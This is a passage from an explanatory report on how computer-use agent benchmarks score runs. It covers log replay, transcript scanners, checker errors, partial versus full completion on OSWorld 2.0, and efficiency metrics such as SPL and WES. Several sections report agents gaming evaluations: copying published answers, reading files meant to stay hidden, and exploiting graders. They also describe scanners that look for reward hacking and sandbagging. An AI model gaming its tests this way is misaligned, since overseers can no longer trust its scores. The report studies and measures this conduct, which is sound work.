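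A replay can also go wrong without stopping. Liu found such a fault in τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench whose software can rescore old runs. For four files, the software rebuilt the environment without the simulated user's tools, so every replayed call to those tools failed. The software issued warnings but carried on, and printed scores 59 to 82 percentage points below the originals. Liu recommends that such programs compare each tool's result with the recorded one and stop if too many differ.

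### Automatic scans

Few people have time to watch thousands of replays, so testers use programs to find the runs worth watching. Some scans need no AI model at all. In one failed run in the audit, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page went on showing "No Results". With the notation from the first section, where aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ the screenshot before it, a program could flag step t whenever

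aₜ = aₜ₋₁ and oₜ₊₁ ≈ oₜ.

In words, the agent repeated its last action and the screen stayed the same. The second condition uses "approximately equal" because a clock or a blinking cursor changes a few pixels.

This kind of repetition was the most common failure in the audit, so the scan could be useful. But Dong and colleagues did not test it against their human labels, and they make no claim about its accuracy. They warn that slow page loads and delayed drawing can trigger it, because the screen may stay the same for a while after a successful click. Timestamps would help rule out some of these cases. The scan would also miss an agent that alternates between two useless actions, or one that clicks a few pixels away each time.

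Other scans use a language model to read the log. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, developed with the UK AI Security Institute, supports both kinds. Its users write scanners, small programs that examine a transcript and return a result. One example scanner in the institute's documentation uses a model to judge, yes or no, whether a misconfigured environment prevented the agent from completing its task. METR's *Running Scout Scans* lists scanners for broken environments, reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the test) and sandbagging (performing badly on purpose). Users can compare a scanner's answers with human labels before relying on it.

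These tools have turned up problems that scores hide. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts and reports refusals and faulty tool use, both of which can make an agent look less capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, another tool that searches transcripts with a language model, on 1,634 transcripts from three of HAL's benchmarks. They found:

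- eight cases on a web-research benchmark in which the agent came across the official answers online, on Hugging Face or in a paper
- an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks
- success rates 13% to 87% higher, depending on the benchmark, in runs where the agent took explicit steps to check its work

The last two results are correlations. An agent may fail for some other reason after its browser crashes, and agents may check their work more often on tasks that are already going well. Kapoor and colleagues also examined a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which shows how often the tool raised a false alarm but not how many cases it missed.

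A separate analysis of the airline benchmark's logs revealed that one scaffold's prompt included actual test examples, and Kapoor and colleagues withdrew its results. The analysis did not reveal the grader's actions in the same benchmark's records, which Liu reported a year later. If a log attributes an action to the wrong author, a scanner reading that log will probably do the same.

### What a log cannot show

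A log covers only the path the agent took through the task. If the agent chose the Format menu and failed, the log doesn't show what the toolbar button would have done. It can also miss events between two screenshots, such as a warning that appeared and vanished while the model was generating its next action.

The log places the model's written reasoning just before the action, but it does not show whether the reasoning caused the action. The model might have clicked in the same place whatever it had written. Some companies also supply a summary instead of the full reasoning. One sign of this is an output token count much larger than the visible text would need.

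If the agent writes that it will click Save and then clicks Cancel, something went wrong between the stated plan and the action. An action that matches the plan is weaker evidence about how the agent chose it, because the agent could have written the same text while choosing on other grounds.

Testers need an experiment to find out whether the reasoning affected the action. They could restore the machine to the moment before the action, replace the reasoning r with a different version r′, and let the model continue many times from each version. They would then compare P(a | h, r) with P(a | h, r′), the probabilities of the original action a given the same history h and each version of the reasoning. If the two are about equal, changing the text made little difference to the choice. If they differ, the text can influence the action, but this doesn't prove that the original reasoning fully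 explained why the agent acted.

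## Checking the final result, and how often the check is wrong

An action log can help explain a score, but most desktop benchmarks don't use it to set the score. Instead, a checker scores the run after it ends, usually by examining only the machine's final state. The checker can reject good work (a false negative) or accept bad work (a false positive). Readers of a leaderboard can't distinguish either error from a correct verdict.

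### A checker taken apart

A simplified checker for the double-spacing task would work like this:

1. It copies `report.docx` from the virtual machine.
2. It opens the file and looks up the line spacing of the first two paragraphs. Word's file format measures ordinary spacing in 240ths of a line, so single spacing is 240 and double spacing is 480.
3. It compares both numbers with 480.
4. It returns 1 if both match and 0 otherwise.

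In symbols, R = 1 if g(s_T) = v and 0 otherwise, where s_T is the final state of the machine, g is the function that extracts the evidence, and v is the expected value, here (480, 480).

Even a program this short can make both kinds of error. Suppose the agent creates a double-spaced paragraph style and applies it to the two paragraphs. The page looks right, but the number 480 is now in the style's definition, and the paragraphs have no spacing value of their own. The checker finds nothing at step 2 and returns 0. If the agent instead double-spaces the whole document, the checker returns 1 because it doesn't check the third paragraph.

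To fix both faults, the checker could look up each paragraph's style and compare the rest of the document with the original. But each fix adds code that may have faults of its own, and someone has to think of the problem first.

### Testing the checkers

In OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues gave much of this work to AI. A coding agent writes the verifier for each application and tests it on results it should accept and results it should reject. A strong computer-use agent then attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and the system saves the final state of each run. An LLM judge reviews each run and decides whether the agent met each criterion. If the judge and the verifier disagree and the verifier is at fault, the coding agent repairs the verifier and reruns it on the same saved state.

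This procedure finds an error only when the judge and the verifier disagree. If both miss the third paragraph, the error goes undetected. Still, Wei and colleagues found that their coded checks matched human verdicts more closely than an LLM judge did, especially when success depended on details that don't show up in a screenshot.

*OSWorld 2.0* uses a language model with a list of yes-or-no questions to judge results that are hard to check with code, such as whether an email suits its context or an edited image looks as requested. The developers tested each judging prompt on correct results and on similar but wrong ones, and kept it only if the model's answers were consistently accurate. These judgments account for 11.53% of the total score, and for no more than half the score on any task.

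The developers also looked for both kinds of checker error before release. Two people independently completed each task, and several strong agents attempted it, partly to find solutions that the task's author had not expected. In the paper's example of a loophole, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but the checker tests only the places along the way, so a driving route also passes.

### Checkpoints and partial credit

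With a single pass or fail, an agent that forgets the last step of a two-hour job gets the same score as one that never started. Checkpoints separate the two. Suppose task i has several checkpoints, numbered j, whose weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the agent met checkpoint j and 0 if it didn't. The task then has two scores:

- partial score: Pᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼcᵢⱼ
- full completion: Fᵢ = 1 if every cᵢⱼ = 1, and 0 otherwise

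A benchmark reports the average of one or both over all its tasks. Epoch AI calls the second average binary accuracy, and Anthropic calls it the strict pass rate.

One task in OSWorld 2.0 is to file an expense claim. The table below uses invented checkpoints and weights for a task of this kind.

| Checkpoint | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount is correct | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
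| The employee's details are correct | 0.2 | Met | Met |
| The receipts are attached | 0.2 | Met | Met |
| The claim has been submitted | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| **Partial score** | | **0.7** | **0.7** |
| **Full completion** | | **0** | **0** |

Agent A left a correct draft that needs one more click, while Agent B sent the employer a claim for the wrong amount. Most people would much rather have A's result, but both agents get the same score. Partial credit measures how much of the specification the agent met, which is a poor guide to how useful the result is or how much work it would take to fix.

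The choice of score can also change the ranking. In Wei and colleagues' tests, which average 6.9 equally weighted checks per task, Gemini 3 Flash fully completed more tasks than EvoCUA-8B (16.4% to 10.9%) but earned slightly less partial credit (37.0% to 38.1%). At the top, GPT-5.4 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about 4 points on full completion (68.3% to 64.4%) and about 12 on partial credit (88.4% to 76.6%).

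### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

The gap between the two scores is especially wide on OSWorld 2.0 because its 108 tasks are so long, taking a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In the *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task at its highest reasoning setting, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. Tasks involve an average of 2.44 applications or websites, up from 1.35 in the original.

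For the expense claim, the agent has to follow a tutorial in a PDF, find the right amount among disorganized receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and enter everything in an old-fashioned web portal. Some tasks also have conditions that are hidden at the start or change during the run, and separate checks cover safety. The checkpoints apply to the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order.

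The best agent at release was Claude Opus 4.8, run at its highest reasoning setting and allowed to send several inputs per turn. It fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the partial score, so the other 79.4% of tasks contribute 34.2 points. That is an average of about 43% credit each, so a typical failure was far from complete.

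GPT-5.5 was about 5 points behind on partial credit, at 49.5%, but it completed 13% of tasks. Raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning setting from medium to maximum increased its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but lowered its full completion rate from 9.3% to 8.3%. The drop in full completion is a single task, so it could easily be chance.

By September 2026, scores of 62% to 73% were in circulation. Next to the 20.6% at release, they suggest that agents had become three times as good within months. But all of them are partial scores:

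| System | Partial score | Full completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% | Not given | OpenAI's launch figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | Not given | August release, offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | Not given | August release, offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Not given | Anthropic's first figure |
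| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | August release, offline tasks only |
| Sai, from Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular's own run |

OpenAI labels the three offline figures as partial scores in its results table. The Snorkel AI run appears with both scores on the company's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. Steel.dev classifies the other three rows, noting the type of score beside each entry.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, wrongly described Sai's 73% as a success rate and inferred that roughly three-quarters of the tasks could run without human help, although Sai had completed fewer than three in ten.

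As of December 5, 2026, Claude Opus 5 has the highest full-completion score on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, at 44.33%, with a partial score of 77.67%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports nearly the same partial score, 77.9%, and full completion of 41.7%. The highest partial score overall, 89.3%, is from the launch page for Claude Fable 5.2, but it covers only the offline tasks in the newer version 2.1. The leaderboard doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so its best full-completion score probably lags behind what the newest models can do.

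The 44.33% needs some caution too. One run of all 108 tasks can't produce it, since 47 completed tasks would give 43.5% and 48 would give 44.4%. It equals 43 out of 97, so the entry may leave some tasks out. The leaderboard has a second entry for Claude Opus 5, with the same reasoning setting and the same way of sending inputs, at only 31.43% full completion and 68.31% partial credit. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, which may explain part of the gap.

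Repairs to the benchmark also make scores harder to compare. Anthropic ran the August release with later corrections from the benchmark's developers and added its own fixes to the task setup and grading scripts. With these changes, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4%, about 5 points more than the same model scored in Anthropic's first report, though some of the increase could be chance. Claude Fable 5.1's result includes zeros for tasks on which its safety filters intervened, so it probably understates what the model can do.

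Claude Opus 5's partial scores at its highest reasoning setting range from 68.3% to 77.7%. That 9.4-point spread is wider than the 7-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A comparison of two models therefore needs to use the same release, tasks, grader and type of score.

### Good work scored as failure

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues used their audit of 150 failed runs to estimate how often a recorded failure is wrong. All the runs came from public logs. Of these, 57 were attempts by three agents at OSWorld-Verified, and the other 93 were attempts by web agents at four other benchmarks, taken from the AgentRewardBench collection. They selected the runs using a seeded random procedure that spread the sample across agents and, for OSWorld, application types.

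People reviewed 104 runs, made up of the 74 on which the two LLM judges disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure and 30 on which the judges agreed. When the two human groups agreed on a label, that label was used, and otherwise a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 runs kept the label the two LLM judges had given them.

Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs (10.7% of all 150), the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken, meaning it was impossible under the conditions of the run or its reference answer was out of date.

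| Benchmark | Runs | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–14% |

(The last column applies the audit's own method, the Wilson interval, to each benchmark's counts.)

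The type of error depends on how a benchmark checks its results. WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, checks many answers by comparing text. In one run, the agent had to find the posts recommending a single book among the top ten in a books forum. It correctly listed all five, but the checker marked its answer wrong. AssistantBench asks questions about the live web, so its problems come from outside the benchmark. An agent looking for a place to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo, switched to Google and met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots.

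In eight runs, OSWorld's checkers rejected valid solutions they weren't written to accept. Some of its tasks were also broken. One involved the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery, and the system folder that should hold the information was empty. The audit found no errors in WorkArena, which checks records in the business software ServiceNow, but it covered only 24 runs, so a true error rate of 10% is still plausible.

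The confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for uncertainty in the labels. On the 104 runs that all four labelers saw, Claude Sonnet labeled 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each labeled 13.5% as wrong, and the other human group labeled 20.2% as wrong. Agreement between people and models was weak (κ between 0.19 and 0.32), although these runs were chosen to be harder than average. The audit is good evidence that wrong failure verdicts are common, but it is too imprecise to use for correcting scores.

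A correction would also need the opposite error rate, and Dong and colleagues did not check any runs scored as passes. To see why that matters, let p be the share of tasks an agent really completes, a the share of good results that the checker rejects, and b the share of bad results that it accepts. The reported score is then

S = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If an agent scores 60% and 14% of its recorded failures were actually successes, the rate the audit found for OSWorld, then the checker wrongly failed it on 5.6% of all tasks (14% of 40%). The agent's true success rate is 65.6% if the checker never passes bad work. But if the checker also wrongly passed it on 5.6% of all tasks, the two errors cancel and the true rate is 60%.

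The share of failures that are marked wrongly also tends to grow as agents improve. If 5 tasks in 100 are broken, they make up a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but half the failures of one that scores 90%. Differences between high-scoring agents may therefore depend heavily on the tasks that still have faults.

### Credit for work not done

The best evidence on undeserved passes comes from a study of other kinds of agent benchmark. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, most of them in coding, web research and machine-learning research. A score has what they call protocol validity if an agent can't earn it without the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Their audit asks three questions about each run:

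1. Did the test expose a shortcut, such as a published answer or a readable grading file?
2. Did the agent use it?
3. Did the result earn credit that makes the agent look more capable than it is?

One task asks for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The agent submitted the best known network, which has 60 comparisons and is public. The log contained no sign of a search for a solution, and the grader gave full marks. The answer to all three questions is yes, even though the agent may have broken no rule. If an agent opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, the answer to the second question is no, and the score still counts.

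An LLM judge, GPT-5.5 by default, answers the questions and must cite the log, the submitted work and the grader's output. On 53 runs that people had labeled, it caught 29 of 38 cases of copying from a source and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. It missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, so its counts may be somewhat low.

Shao and colleagues found undeserved credit in 67.0% of the 494 passing runs (out of 960 attempts) on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, where agents mostly found the source paper and copied its solution. The rate on AutoLab was 66.7%, from only 36 runs. No other group exceeded 21.7%, and five had no cases. These percentages are not error rates for agent benchmarks in general, because the Frontier Science figure covers only passing runs and, for five of the benchmarks, the researchers had picked out suspicious runs in advance.

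To measure how much a shortcut was worth, they compared scores with and without it:

G = S_exploit − S_intended.

In the five cases with a suitable comparison, the gap ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest gap was on Frontier Science, where answers that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. The largest was on WildClawBench, where a fault in the grader gave full marks to an empty submission, so no clever exploit was needed.

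In other cases, agents have obtained answers by illegitimate means, such as reading files that the testers meant to keep hidden.

These rates don't carry over to desktop benchmarks, where nobody has published a comparable audit of passes. But similar shortcuts exist there. The *OSWorld 2.0* developers searched for ways to earn credit through files, browser storage, project metadata and direct requests to the websites' software. Such a search covers only the tricks that people and current agents can find. Shao and colleagues advise repeating the audit whenever the tasks, the agents, the surrounding software or the grader changes, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

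## Comparing the number of steps with a reference path

A checker's verdict doesn't include how many steps a run took. A simple measure of efficiency is the number of steps in a known good solution, called the reference path, divided by the number the agent took. Robotics researchers proposed a score of this kind in 2018, and later scores for computer-use agents are similar in form.

### Success weighted by Path Length

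Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended how to test robots that have to find their way to a place or an object, usually in a simulated building. Their main score is Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of test runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. The maximum in the denominator keeps the ratio from going above 1.

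A robot scores 0.5 if it always reaches the goal but takes routes twice as long as necessary, or if it reaches the goal only half the time but takes the shortest route when it does. If it succeeds half the time and its routes are twice as long as necessary, it scores 0.25. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good result in an unfamiliar, reasonably complex building.

The formula requires ℓ, the length of the shortest path. In a simulated building, a program can calculate it from the floor plan. A desktop has no such plan, and even if every screen offered only 50 sensible actions, there would be more than 300 million possible sequences of five. Testers of computer-use agents therefore use a path that somebody has found, which may not be the shortest.

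SPL also has faults that Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, list openly while still recommending it:

- Every failure scores 0. A robot that crosses 30 meters and stops just outside the permitted distance does no better than one that never moves.
- The score is noisy. If a robot follows nearly the same path each time but stops sometimes just inside the limit and sometimes just outside it, its score jumps between a high value and 0.
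- Turning on the spot costs nothing, because it adds no distance. On a desktop, any action that the testers don't count is free in the same way.
- Scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable. One unnecessary step brings a 3-step task down to 0.75 but a 30-step task only to 0.97.

The shortest path may not be the fastest either. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that a route with tight turns around obstacles can take a robot longer than a wider, smoother one.

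### How OSWorld-Human got its reference paths

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) supplies the missing reference path length, ℓ, for all 369 OSWorld tasks. Most of these tasks come from a real question, such as a forum post about browser settings, and the replies often explain what to do. Two computer science graduate students translated those explanations into OSWorld's actions by hand. Where a task had no usable source, they worked out the steps themselves and compared the result with OSWorld's reference file.

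The people who wrote the reference paths went through the dataset twice and checked each other's paths until they agreed. Then they carried out every path in the OSWorld virtual machine and confirmed that the checker passed it. The paths contain no screen coordinates, since a button's position can differ between machines.

The students allowed keyboard shortcuts, which they thought a typical user would know. They did not allow scripts, except in tasks about the operating system or tasks whose original source used a script. So each path is the shortest that two careful people could find under those rules.

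Each task has two reference paths. The single-action path counts every click and keystroke command separately. The grouped path counts several actions as one step if the agent could choose all of them from the same screenshot. For example, if the task is to print a report in black and white, and the dialog box shows both the black-and-white checkbox and the Print button, the agent can click both without a new screenshot, so the grouped path counts the two clicks as one step. Abhyankar and colleagues give another example in their conference slides, in which grouping reduces 11 steps to 2.

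| Application | Single actions | Grouped actions |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Thunderbird | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Chrome | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| VLC | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Operating system | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| VS Code | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GIMP | 2.8 | 2.0 |

(Average steps per task.)

Grouping helps most in a spreadsheet, where the cells stay in place while the agent fills them in. It helps least in Chrome, because a click often loads a new page. The grouped path is a target for agents that can send several inputs at once. An agent that followed the Calc paths perfectly but sent its inputs one at a time would take roughly three times as many steps as the grouped paths.

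### The Weighted Efficiency Score

Abhyankar and colleagues turn these paths into a Weighted Efficiency Score, or WES. The first part is close to SPL:

WES⁺ = (1/n) Σₜ rₜ · t_human / t_agent

For each task t, rₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the fraction is the number of reference steps divided by the number of steps the agent took. Unlike SPL, the formula has no maximum in the denominator, so an agent that succeeds in fewer steps than the reference path scores more than 1 for that task.

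The second part is a penalty for wasting steps on failures:

WES = WES⁺ · (1 − t̄_fail / S)

Here t̄_fail is the average number of steps in the agent's failed runs and S is its step budget.

The table shows six of the 16 agents that *OSWorld-Human* scored from published OSWorld runs. The WES⁺ columns come from a review draft of the paper, because the newest version gives only the combined score.

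| Agent (step budget) | Success | WES⁺ single | WES⁺ grouped | WES single | WES grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 (50) | 41.4% | 28.2% | 17.4% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 (100) | 40.3% | 23.7% | 14.3% | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| InfantAgent (50) | 35.0% | 13.3% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 (50) | 34.5% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO (50) | 23.7% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
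| GPT-4 with accessibility tree (15) | 11.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

(Success rates are from the newest version. The draft's are up to about two points higher.)

All of these agents date from 2025 or earlier, and the best systems now complete more than twice as many OSWorld tasks, so the table is useful for seeing how the score works but not for judging current agents.

*OSWorld-Human* has reported a different range for excess steps in each version. The first, a 2025 workshop paper, found that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times the necessary number of steps. The review draft gave 1.5 to 2.4 times for the best agents, and the MLSys 2026 abstract gives 2.7 to 4.3 times.

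The range rose between the last two versions because the scoring changed, not because agents became more wasteful. The draft divided the success rate of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 by its two WES⁺ scores (41.4 / 28.2 = 1.5 and 41.4 / 17.4 = 2.4). The newest version divides the same success rate by the agent's two WES scores (41.4 / 15.6 = 2.7 and 41.4 / 9.6 = 4.3). The draft reported the penalty for failures separately as WES⁻, a number between 0 and −1, while the newest version multiplies it into the score. For this agent the multiplier is about 0.55, which means its failed runs used an average of about 22 of their 50 steps.

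The 2.7 and 4.3 therefore mix two things, extra steps on tasks the agent completed and time spent on tasks it didn't. As an estimate of extra steps on completed tasks, the older 1.5 and 2.4 are better. (One row of the results can't come from the new penalty at all. GPT-4o with screenshots and the accessibility tree rises from 6.7% to 8.5%, and a penalty can only lower a score.)

A more serious problem is that the multiplier depends on how long the failed runs were but not on how many there were. If an agent completed 368 of the 369 tasks exactly along the reference paths and ran out of steps on the last one, t̄_fail would equal S and the agent would score 0. An agent that completed a tenth of the tasks and gave up on the rest after one of the 50 allowed steps would score 9.8%.

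In the 2025 results, Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 completed 34.5% of tasks and UI-TARS-72B-DPO only 23.7%, but UI-TARS has the higher WES because it spent fewer steps on its failures. Today's agents fail on perhaps one OSWorld task in ten, so a few long failures would determine their scores.

Other testers avoid this by measuring efficiency only on successful runs. *OSReward* (2026) grades each success on a three-level scale. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports the median ratio of agent steps to human steps and the share of successes within one, two or three times the human step count. These figures are easier to interpret, but a weak agent may look efficient because it succeeds only on easy tasks. Comparing two agents on tasks both completed would remove most of that advantage.

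### Where the time goes

Abhyankar and colleagues count steps mainly as a stand-in for waiting time. To see how the two are related, they timed two agents on 39 OSWorld tasks. At each step, Agent S2, running on GPT-4.1, makes a plan, finds the coordinates with a smaller model, acts, and checks whether the action worked. GTA1 generates several plans at once with OpenAI's o3 and uses another call to judge which is best.

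| Share of time | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53% | 75% |
| Reflection or judging | 34% | 23% |
| Finding coordinates | 4% | 2% |
| Screenshots and actions | 3% | 1% |

(Agent S2 spends another 3% looking up advice at the start of the task.)

An agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a typical user less than 30 seconds. Nearly all of the agent's time would have gone on calls to large models, since the machine rarely caused delays.

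Later steps in a run also took up to three times as long as early ones. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the history of all previous steps, so the prompt keeps growing. Total time therefore grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose the time per step rises steadily from 10 to 30 seconds over a 50-step run. The whole run takes about 1,000 seconds, while a run that finishes after 25 steps takes about 375, so doubling the steps multiplies the time by about 2.7.

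Step counts can't be used to compare how long different agents take. On a task that involved creating a restricted user account, Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long, because each of its steps required more model calls.

Abhyankar and colleagues report that GTA1's calls cost an average of $2.43 per task, but the token costs in their table add up to about $307 for the 39 tasks, or $7.87 each.

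Many of GTA1's extra steps were repetitions. In failed runs of more than 50 steps, loops caused by bad coordinates took up 66% of the steps. In one run, the agent had to make Bing the default search engine. The planning model correctly described what to click in the settings, but the smaller model kept choosing a point near the browser's tabs. Ten such loops used 72 of the 100 steps. Models have become much better at finding elements on the screen since then, so these loops are probably less common now.

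Newer agents are still slow. *OSExpert* (2026) found that agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on complex tasks, partly because they replanned after every change on the screen. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,910 very small web tasks, such as setting a date or filtering a table. A person completes one of these tasks in an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds. The fastest combination of model and input format took 3.7 times as long.

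### A score per step when nobody knows the shortest path

Hand-made reference paths are practical for tasks of 3 to 13 steps. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests much longer tasks on the live web. One of its 200 tasks is to list ten knee surgeons in New York in a spreadsheet, check that each performs a certain operation, and leave all their profile pages open. Nobody knows the smallest number of steps for a task like this, and it could change whenever one of the websites changes.

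Their score, trajectory efficiency, does without a reference path:

E = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ / nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of steps the agent took on task i, and sᵢ is the share of the task's requirements that an LLM judge marked as met. Tasks have about six requirements on average.

| Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with all requirements met | Steps | Trajectory efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
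| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% | 81.3 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% | 80.4 | 0.79% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4% | 10.5% | 41.7 | 1.12% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.0% | 1.0% | 76.6 | 0.23% |

An agent would score 100% only if it finished every task in one step. Agents completed almost no tasks in fewer than about 15 steps, so even a perfect run on one of the simplest tasks would score around 6.7%, and a perfect run of 60 steps would score 1.7%. Jang and colleagues present the best result, 1.15%, as evidence that agents are very inefficient, but the absolute score is a poor measure of how many steps agents waste. It can be used to compare agents on the same tasks.

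The comparison can also mislead because the score doesn't discount partial work, and the first requirements of a task are often the quickest to meet. GPT-5.4-mini nearly ties with GPT-5.4, although it fully completes less than a third as many tasks. An agent that met one of six requirements in five steps and then stopped would score 3.3%, almost three times the best result in the table.

The definition of a step affects the ranking too. Jang and colleagues count one step per model call. GPT-5.4 sends an average of 2.03 actions per call, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 always sends one. If each action counted as a step, GPT-5.4's average run would be about 131 steps long and its efficiency roughly 0.6%, well below the 1.06% of Claude Opus 4.6. Counting actions is better for measuring how directly the agent worked through the websites, though the number of calls is a better guide to how long a user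 waits.

### One example scored three ways

Suppose a task has a reference path of 10 steps and a budget of 100. Agent A completes it in 20 steps. Agent B meets half of the requirements and gives up after 50 steps. The last row of the table treats the two runs as if a single agent had made them on two such tasks.

| | SPL, counted in steps | WES | Trajectory efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A succeeds in 20 steps | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 1/20 = 5% |
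| Agent B fails after 50 steps | 0 | 0 | 0.5/50 = 1% |
| One agent with both runs | (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 | 0.25 × (1 − 50/100) = 0.125 | (5% + 1%)/2 = 3% |

(Agent A has no failed runs, so the WES multiplier is taken as 1.)

The length of the failed run doesn't affect SPL, but it halves the agent's WES. Trajectory efficiency includes partial credit for the half-finished work. With a budget of 50 steps, the same two runs would have a WES of 0, and the other two scores would stay the same. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with unstated rules, squares a similar human-to-agent ratio, which would lower Agent A's 0.5 to 0.25.

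None of the three scores shows which of Agent A's 20 steps it could have left out.

### When the reference path is not the best path

People don't reliably find the shortest path. In ComponentBench, a person carried out each task twice, and Guan and colleagues kept the shorter attempt after removing accidental resets. The browser study that reports successes within one, two or three times the human step count uses a later attempt by a person who had already tried the task once without practice. It describes these paths as efficient references, not as proof that no shorter path exists.

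People also take different routes through the same task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compared keystrokes by people and by an agent on 84 tasks in text-based terminal programs. The agent's paths resembled the human ones more closely on tasks where people had followed similar routes. On the other tasks, a single reference path is one choice among several. An unedited recording of a person also contains a lot of navigation and correction. People used 42.4% of their input to move around and 8.2% to delete things, compared with 14.2% and 0.9% for the agent.

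An agent that can write scripts may take far fewer steps than a human path. In the task about knee surgeons, GPT-5.4 encoded its whole table inside one Python action, decoded it on the machine and pasted it into the spreadsheet at once. Jang and colleagues saw this method in eight runs. A person who filled in the cells one by one would need dozens of steps.

SPL would cap the credit for such a shortcut at 1, but WES⁺ has no cap. An agent that replaced a 13-step reference path with a single script would score 13 for that task, enough to make up for 12 complete failures. Scripts can replace much of the mouse and menu work in OSWorld, so this could easily distort the scores of newer agents. A cap would prevent that, but it would also hide how many steps the shortcut saved.

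Some steps that look unnecessary, such as a last look at the screen after saving a file, prevent errors. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) lists skipped verification among the known causes of failure on OSWorld 2.0.

An agent that skips checks can get a higher efficiency score than a more reliable agent that makes them. Suppose the reference path has 10 steps. One agent follows it exactly and succeeds 80% of the time, so its expected success weighted by path length (SPL) is 0.80. Another adds two steps of checking and succeeds 95% of the time. Its expected SPL is slightly lower, at 0.95 × 10/12 = 0.79, even though it fails only a quarter as often.

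A check that adds k steps to a perfect path of length ℓ improves SPL only if it raises the success rate by a factor of more than (ℓ + k)/ℓ. A single checking step would have to raise the success rate by more than a third on a 3-step task, but by just over 1% on a 100-step task. Efficiency scores therefore penalize checking most on short tasks, and most of OSWorld's reference paths are short.

### Steps, tokens and dollars

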